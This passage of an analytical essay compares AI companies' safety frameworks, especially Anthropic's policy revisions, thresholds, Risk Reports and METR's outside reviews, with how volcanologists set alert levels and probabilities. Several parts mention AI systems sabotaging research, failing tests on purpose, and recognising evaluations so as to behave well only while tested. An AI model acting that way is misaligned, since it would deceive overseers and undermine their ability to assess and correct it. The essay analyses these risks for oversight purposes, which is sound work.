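In another 2024 change, which is harder to classify, Anthropic lengthened one of its limits on the time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. More thorough tests are valuable, but with a longer interval, a model could pass a threshold and go undetected for longer.

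In May 2025, Anthropic lowered a required protection by excluding insiders from the threats it had to cover. For biological weapons, Anthropic argued that a widely shared jailbreak is a more likely danger than a stolen model. For automated research, it argued that the danger is sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on theft.

The argument about sabotage is sound within its scope, but the one about weapons has a gap. An employee who stole a model could publish it, and many people would then have it without safeguards. Theft can be worth guarding against even if it is the less likely route.

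The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to apply it. A company learns most about a requirement when it prepares to meet it, so it would often make an honest correction then, or a change because the requirement was too hard. The published reasons fit both explanations, and the change of wording does not show whether Anthropic removed any actual defence.

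### The promise to pause

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept the safeguards already in use but weakened its commitment to future ones. It cited ambiguous test results, safeguards it could not achieve alone, and governments' shift towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic chose to change the commitment openly. It said it could instead have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

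GovAI mentions another argument for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. CVGHM had a similar problem at Agung, where the highest level meant a mass evacuation. Developers and volcano agencies may report levels more honestly if each step on the scale requires less of them.

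The old promise had also always been conditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to act. According to GovAI, the 2026 change reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

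GovAI's analysts raise serious objections to dropping the promise to pause. They believe it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a pause would have shown the world that the danger was real, and Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny if it broke its promise.Endorsing a release in a report that acknowledges high risk will not have the same effect. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so some now trust its other commitments less. Rival companies that copied the original policy may copy the retreat without adopting the new reporting. The analysts also argue that if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

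The same analysts nevertheless became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would break or explain away. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with other developers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

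On balance, the rewrite lowered the protection that outsiders could count on for future models. It may also have corrected an error, but that depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. Nobody can now find out, because the company withdrew the promise before it had to be kept.

One of the new promises in Anthropic's policy is to delay development while the company is clearly ahead. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress can release it from the delay even if its own model is as dangerous as before. The equivalent at a volcano would be reopening the crater path because a rival tour company had started using it.

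### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic also changed what its thresholds measure. In 2025, a model met the upper weapons threshold if it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, including by greatly speeding up existing work. A model meets the current threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The current threshold applies only to weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic says its May 2026 revision more closely matches the threat it is concerned about.

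That may be so, but the new threshold is narrower in at least one way. It excludes a model that greatly speeds up a state programme without replacing a leading specialist, which could have crossed the old threshold. The company's own response is also weaker, since the security standard it used to expect at this level is now part of its recommendations to the industry. When Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, readers could not infer whether the model would have crossed it as defined in 2025.

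Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy altogether, along with a commitment to keep assessing cyberattack skills. GovAI found no explanation in the policy and suggested that Anthropic might consider these dangers unlikely to be catastrophic. About six months later, OpenAI gave a model its highest rating for cyberattack skills. Anthropic may still guard against cyberattacks under its other policies, but without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether the removal corrected a mistake.

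The research threshold has been the hardest to define. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research three times as productive but shortages of chips and data slowed everything else down, leaving overall progress unchanged. It reasoned that this trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold. The definition also affects when Anthropic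 must get an external review. A review is required if a model has crossed the threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, and that review may be private.

Four months after narrowing the threshold, Anthropic told investors that it had met the narrower version. This is some evidence that the company did not narrow the threshold to put it out of reach.

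### When a rival lowers the bar

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

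The clause rests on the same argument as Anthropic's, that one company's safeguards achieve less when a rival has none. The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and safeguards "more protective" than those of a developer with almost none could still protect very little. The requirement to announce the change is the most useful part for outsiders, who would at least know about a downgrade and could question the reasons.

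Anthropic must also publish its changes, but it can wait until the day they take effect, so the public may learn of a lower requirement only when it begins to apply. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also says it will try not to make its listed safety goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to reach them, which is closer in spirit to Long Valley's rule.

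## Should scientists give levels, probabilities or arguments?

In the autumn of 2017, the volcanologists watching Agung made two kinds of forecast. They set an alert level, which they lowered on 29 October, and they estimated the chance of an eruption within two weeks, which was 50% on 17 October and still 40% in mid-November. Someone who knew only the level would have thought the danger much smaller than someone who knew only the percentages. Volcanologists disagree about whether scientists should provide levels or probabilities. AI developers have a similar choice, and since 2024 Anthropic has been moving towards a third option, a written argument that the risk is low.

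### Papale's case against levels

Papale, a volcanologist at Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, argued in 2017 that scientists at high-risk volcanoes should stop setting alert levels. Conditions inside a volcano change continuously, and nothing underground corresponds to the line between Yellow and Orange. People draw these lines to attach actions to them. A scientist who changes the level therefore triggers those actions, even if the scale contains no instructions, because officials could hardly justify evacuating a town while the level stayed the same.

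Deciding whether to evacuate means weighing lives against livelihoods, so Papale considers it a political choice for people with a public mandate. In most countries, volcanologists have no such mandate but end up making the decision anyway, with only words such as "elevated" and "imminent" to guide them. If it goes wrong, they face the consequences alone. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, for example, Italian prosecutors put seven experts on trial over how they had handled uncertainty in their advice, although appeal judges later cleared most of them. Papale notes that giving up levels would free volcanologists from making such decisions, but does not give legal protection as a reason to do so.

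A level also makes scientists look more certain than they are. Announcing Orange implies that they know the volcano's condition and what tends to follow. But they can't observe the magma directly, and better instruments would remove only part of their uncertainty, because tiny differences in starting conditions can produce very different outcomes. Weather forecasters measure the atmosphere directly and around the clock, and they still forecast in probabilities. Papale criticises New Zealand's Volcanic Unrest Index on similar grounds. Its numerical ranges remove much of the vagueness, but scientists who use it still sort volcanoes into steps without stating how uncertain the result is.

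### Forecasting with an event tree

Papale thinks volcanologists should give probabilities instead, for example from event trees like those some USGS scientists use. A simple tree for an eruption has three questions. Is the volcano restless? If so, is the cause moving magma, or only hot water and gas? If magma is moving, will it erupt within a set time? The figures below are invented.

| Question | Quiet week | Earthquakes begin | Ground swells and gas increases |
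|---|---|---|---|
| Will the volcano be restless? | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| If so, is moving magma the cause? | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| If so, will the magma erupt within a week? | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of an eruption within a week | 0.06% | 3% | 20% |

In the last column, for example, the calculation is 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. Officials who used the cost-loss cut-offs from the earlier invented town would not need the scientists to recommend what to do. They would do nothing in the quiet week, close the crater path and move hospital patients once the earthquakes began, and evacuate everyone when the ground swelled.

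Papale wants a range for each answer rather than a single figure. Suppose that in the last column the scientists put the chance that magma is moving at 60% to 95%, and the chance that it then erupts at 10% to 40%. The combined chance could be from 6% to 38%. The two chances are unlikely to be both at their lowest or both at their highest, but the town's 10% cut-off for evacuation lies inside the combined range, so officials would still have to decide how cautious to be.

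The first estimates can come from past eruptions, similar volcanoes or expert opinion, and scientists revise them as new measurements arrive. This lets them make a forecast even for a volcano with few records, although the first estimate may be little more than an informed guess.

Researchers tried giving probabilities in a crisis exercise in February 2014 at Campi Flegrei, a caldera on the edge of Naples. One group simulated the volcano and produced the monitoring data, while the scientists who had to respond did not know what was coming. For the last five months of the scenario, which ended in an imaginary April 2021, the forecasts gave daily probabilities that magma was moving and that an eruption would occur within a week. The probability of unrest stayed at 100% throughout those months. The exercise is evidence that scientists can produce such forecasts as a crisis develops, but it does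 not show that the forecasts would be accurate at a real volcano, because other people had made up this one's behaviour.

Under Papale's scheme, officials would choose the probability at which each action begins, and Papale accepts calling these cut-offs alert levels. Scientists would take no part in choosing them or in deciding when to change the level. The dispute is therefore more about who should set the cut-offs than about whether to have them.

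Papale also accepts ordinary alert levels where precautions are cheap. Diverting a flight costs so little compared with losing an aircraft that even a very small chance of ash justifies it, and pilots need the information quickly. The same reasoning applies to a volcano with few people nearby, where officials can move everyone at little cost. Papale's argument is about places such as Naples, Auckland and Quito, where acting too early or too late would cause heavy losses.

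### Fearnley and Beaven's reply

Fearnley and Beaven replied in 2018 that scientists who give advice cannot confine themselves to science, and should not try to. They start from earlier research on more than 30 cases in which experts advised decision-makers, which found that people use scientific information when it is credible, relevant and legitimate. Credible information is scientifically sound, and relevant information fits the decisions its users make. Information is legitimate when the people involved believe the process that produced it took account of their interests and knowledge.

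A probability can be credible but not relevant to the decision at hand. A 3% chance of an eruption within a week may be an excellent estimate, but is of limited use to a park manager who needs to know whether to open a trail for the weekend and how fast visitors could get out. To give a more useful answer, the scientists have to learn about the trail, the visitors and the manager's other options, which means discussing risk as well as volcanology.

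In Fearnley's interviews at the American observatories, scientists and users broadly agreed that a level is useful for alerting busy people that something has changed and that they should read the notice or make a phone call. One USGS manager called the alert system "the excuse to get into communications and dialogue". Scientists can then explain what the level leaves out, including how worried they are. Fearnley and Beaven suggest that levels may be unnecessary where scientists and officials already talk regularly. They would prefer a simpler scale that uses colours to show how urgently people should pay attention and doesn't describe the eruption.

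Fearnley and Beaven agree with Papale more than the exchange suggests. They accept that scientists should not make non-scientific decisions, and they share Papale's concern about the position that levels put scientists in. They attribute the problem to reducing a complicated situation to a single rising scale, and propose that scientists and officials deliberate together. They also suggest that Papale's view may reflect working at an institute whose main purpose is research, whereas USGS has a duty to serve the public. Their own evidence may likewise reflect its institutional setting, since they interviewed only USGS scientists and people who use USGS alerts.

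### What each side establishes

Papale is right that setting thresholds requires a value judgment, and that probabilities let people with different amounts to lose set different thresholds. But probabilities may not protect scientists from pressure. If a mayor has announced that the town will evacuate at 10%, scientists choosing between 9% and 11% face much the same pressure as scientists choosing between Orange and Red. Papale also observes that people are bad at reasoning about statistics, which is a reason to doubt that a percentage would help most residents.

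Fearnley and Beaven make a good case that American alert levels worked because of the calls, meetings and plans around them. But they did not compare levels with probabilities, and all the observatories they studied used levels. Conversation also has limits, because scientists can telephone a few dozen agencies but not everyone in Naples.

Alert levels and probabilities can be combined. Scientists and officials can agree in advance which actions should follow at which probabilities, and the observatory can publish its estimates along with a simple level to alert everyone else. Scientists at Agung used event trees alongside alert levels, but they also set the level themselves, which Papale would leave to officials.

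Anyone can also score probabilities afterwards. When forecasters give a 20% chance of an eruption, one should follow about a fifth of the time. Agung erupted in the two-week period for which the team had given the lowest of its four estimates, but four forecasts are far too few to judge a method. Hundreds of forecasts from many volcanoes would show whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate the chance of an eruption.

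### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare these capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the probability of harm of a given severity. Under a risk threshold, for example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

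Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule is to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

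Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to, and that harm also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society is defended. Risk thresholds also express different dangers in the same units, so a company can check that it is not spending heavily on a small danger while neglecting a large one. And if a company sets the limit before it has the estimate, it cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

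Despite these advantages, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the worst outcomes may be rare events or ones nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about possible attackers and society's weak points.

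Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Aviation regulators can base limits on long records and well-understood failures, but AI has little history and may fail in new ways. The brief describes capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds, which are hard to measure, and limits on the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The Forum has an interest in thresholds that its member companies can meet, but Koessler and colleagues, who wrote their paper at GovAI, give much the same reasons.

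An event tree helps less with AI than with a volcano. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate experts judge separate stages, such as devising a weapon, obtaining the materials, producing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This is partly to make it harder for a company to arrive at the answer it wants. But if each of the five experts can only narrow the chance of success to between 10% and 50%, the combined chance is between 0.001% and about 3%, so the top of the range is roughly 3,000 times the bottom. At a restless volcano, scientists already know the answer to the first question in the tree, and earlier episodes of unrest give them some guidance on the others.

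A company with a product to release also has a reason to prefer a low estimate, and a low number looks scientific even if its basis is weak.

Even with perfect estimates, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits for AI. This is close to Papale's division of labour, in which experts estimate the danger and public authorities decide how much of it to accept. AI companies still do most of the risk estimation and make most of the decisions about acceptable risk.

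As a compromise, they propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is tolerable, then trace how a model could cause harm, and finally set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high. The risk estimate informs the threshold but doesn't determine it. Staff can then apply the threshold without estimating the risk of catastrophe again for every model.

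### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of disaster from superhuman AI, think the lack of numbers hides the size of the danger. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing for themselves rather than for the institute, reviewed five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They mainly argue that a threshold implies knowledge its designers do not have, a complaint close to Papale's.

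Collman and colleagues object, for example, to Anthropic's statement that a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections", which would be true only if tests reliably detected the ability. They found that several frameworks treated test results as showing the most a model can do, when a result shows only the least, since later users may get more out of the model. None of the frameworks adequately allowed for tests that miss a dangerous ability. To illustrate the problem, the researchers added the missing qualifications, such as "we believe" and "we assess", to sentences from the frameworks.

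They also criticise how companies choose their thresholds. Google looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, but a route that nobody foresaw would have no threshold or test. There may also be several routes to the same harm. A model might help create a dangerous germ because it knows a lot of biology, learns unfamiliar skills quickly, or plans and delegates very well. A company that tested only for knowledge of biology could miss the other two abilities.

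Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk it is creating, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the risk it is willing to accept, and to explain each number. They insist on a figure even when it is a guess, so that others can challenge it. They expect honest figures to be alarming and suspect that companies avoid publishing them for that reason.

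The criticism of testing is strong but somewhat too broad. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless it failed on purpose. Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism by activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, instead of treating uncertain test results as proof of safety.

Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty in a numerical estimate to get the figure it wants and make it look plausible. Collman and colleagues would answer that a published figure at least gives critics something to challenge. Both points are reasonable, but critics can challenge a figure effectively only if they can see how the company arrived at it.

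### From listed controls to a strong argument

Anthropic responded by replacing fixed requirements with arguments. Its first policy specified some details of testing, such as using 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities and leaving a sixfold buffer before the next threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic made these requirements more general. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The idea comes partly from the safety cases used in other industries, in which an operator gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

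In February 2026 Anthropic extended this approach to safeguards for future models, replacing listed controls with the strong arguments it now recommends to the whole industry. It explains that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a future threshold or which protections will be enough.

An argument is more flexible than a fixed list of controls, because a list written in 2023 could require a control that no longer works and omit one that has become essential. An argument also makes a company explain why its protections are enough, rather than just confirm that they are in place.

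Outsiders lose a simple check. An auditor with access to the records could establish whether Anthropic had used 1% of the computing power, but there is no comparable test for whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this flexibility "creates a challenge".

The same revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to make an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks. GovAI points out that the old policy required this case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports may still cover some of the same ground.

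Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind. Its part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four further claims support that one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Each of the four is worded more cautiously, for example as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they do not share the same flaw. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several at once, which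 Anthropic lists among the limitations.

The argument resembles an event tree with words in place of numbers. Anthropic judges that such misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist and that, if it did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If one reader takes these words to mean 1% and 70%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%. Another reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5%, which is 15 times as high. Readers can see from the argument where they might disagree, which they couldn't from a bare probability or level, but they need a shared scale for the words to tell how much they disagree.

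### How far outside review has gone

Outside reviewers are supposed to make up for the loss of simple checks. Under Anthropic's policy, a full review covers the quality of the reasoning, any disagreement with the main claims and whether the company was justified in withholding information from the public. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such work. GovAI's analysts argued early in 2026 that the company was still largely assessing itself, since it set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact.

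Reviewers gained much more access during the autumn. In September, METR had ten working days of access to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR (2026) stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so readers could not treat it as an audit.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had pledged in a White House accord to use outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that it can let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

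*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days later, still followed the older arrangement. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

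In November, the new access led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The disagreement was partly about how to describe an estimate close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more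 informative than "less than two".

A speed-up of 1.97 and one of 2.03 are practically the same, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Papale describes the same problem at volcanoes. A published range would have shown readers how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had reached it.

Outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important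 evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with full access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure what to conclude from it.
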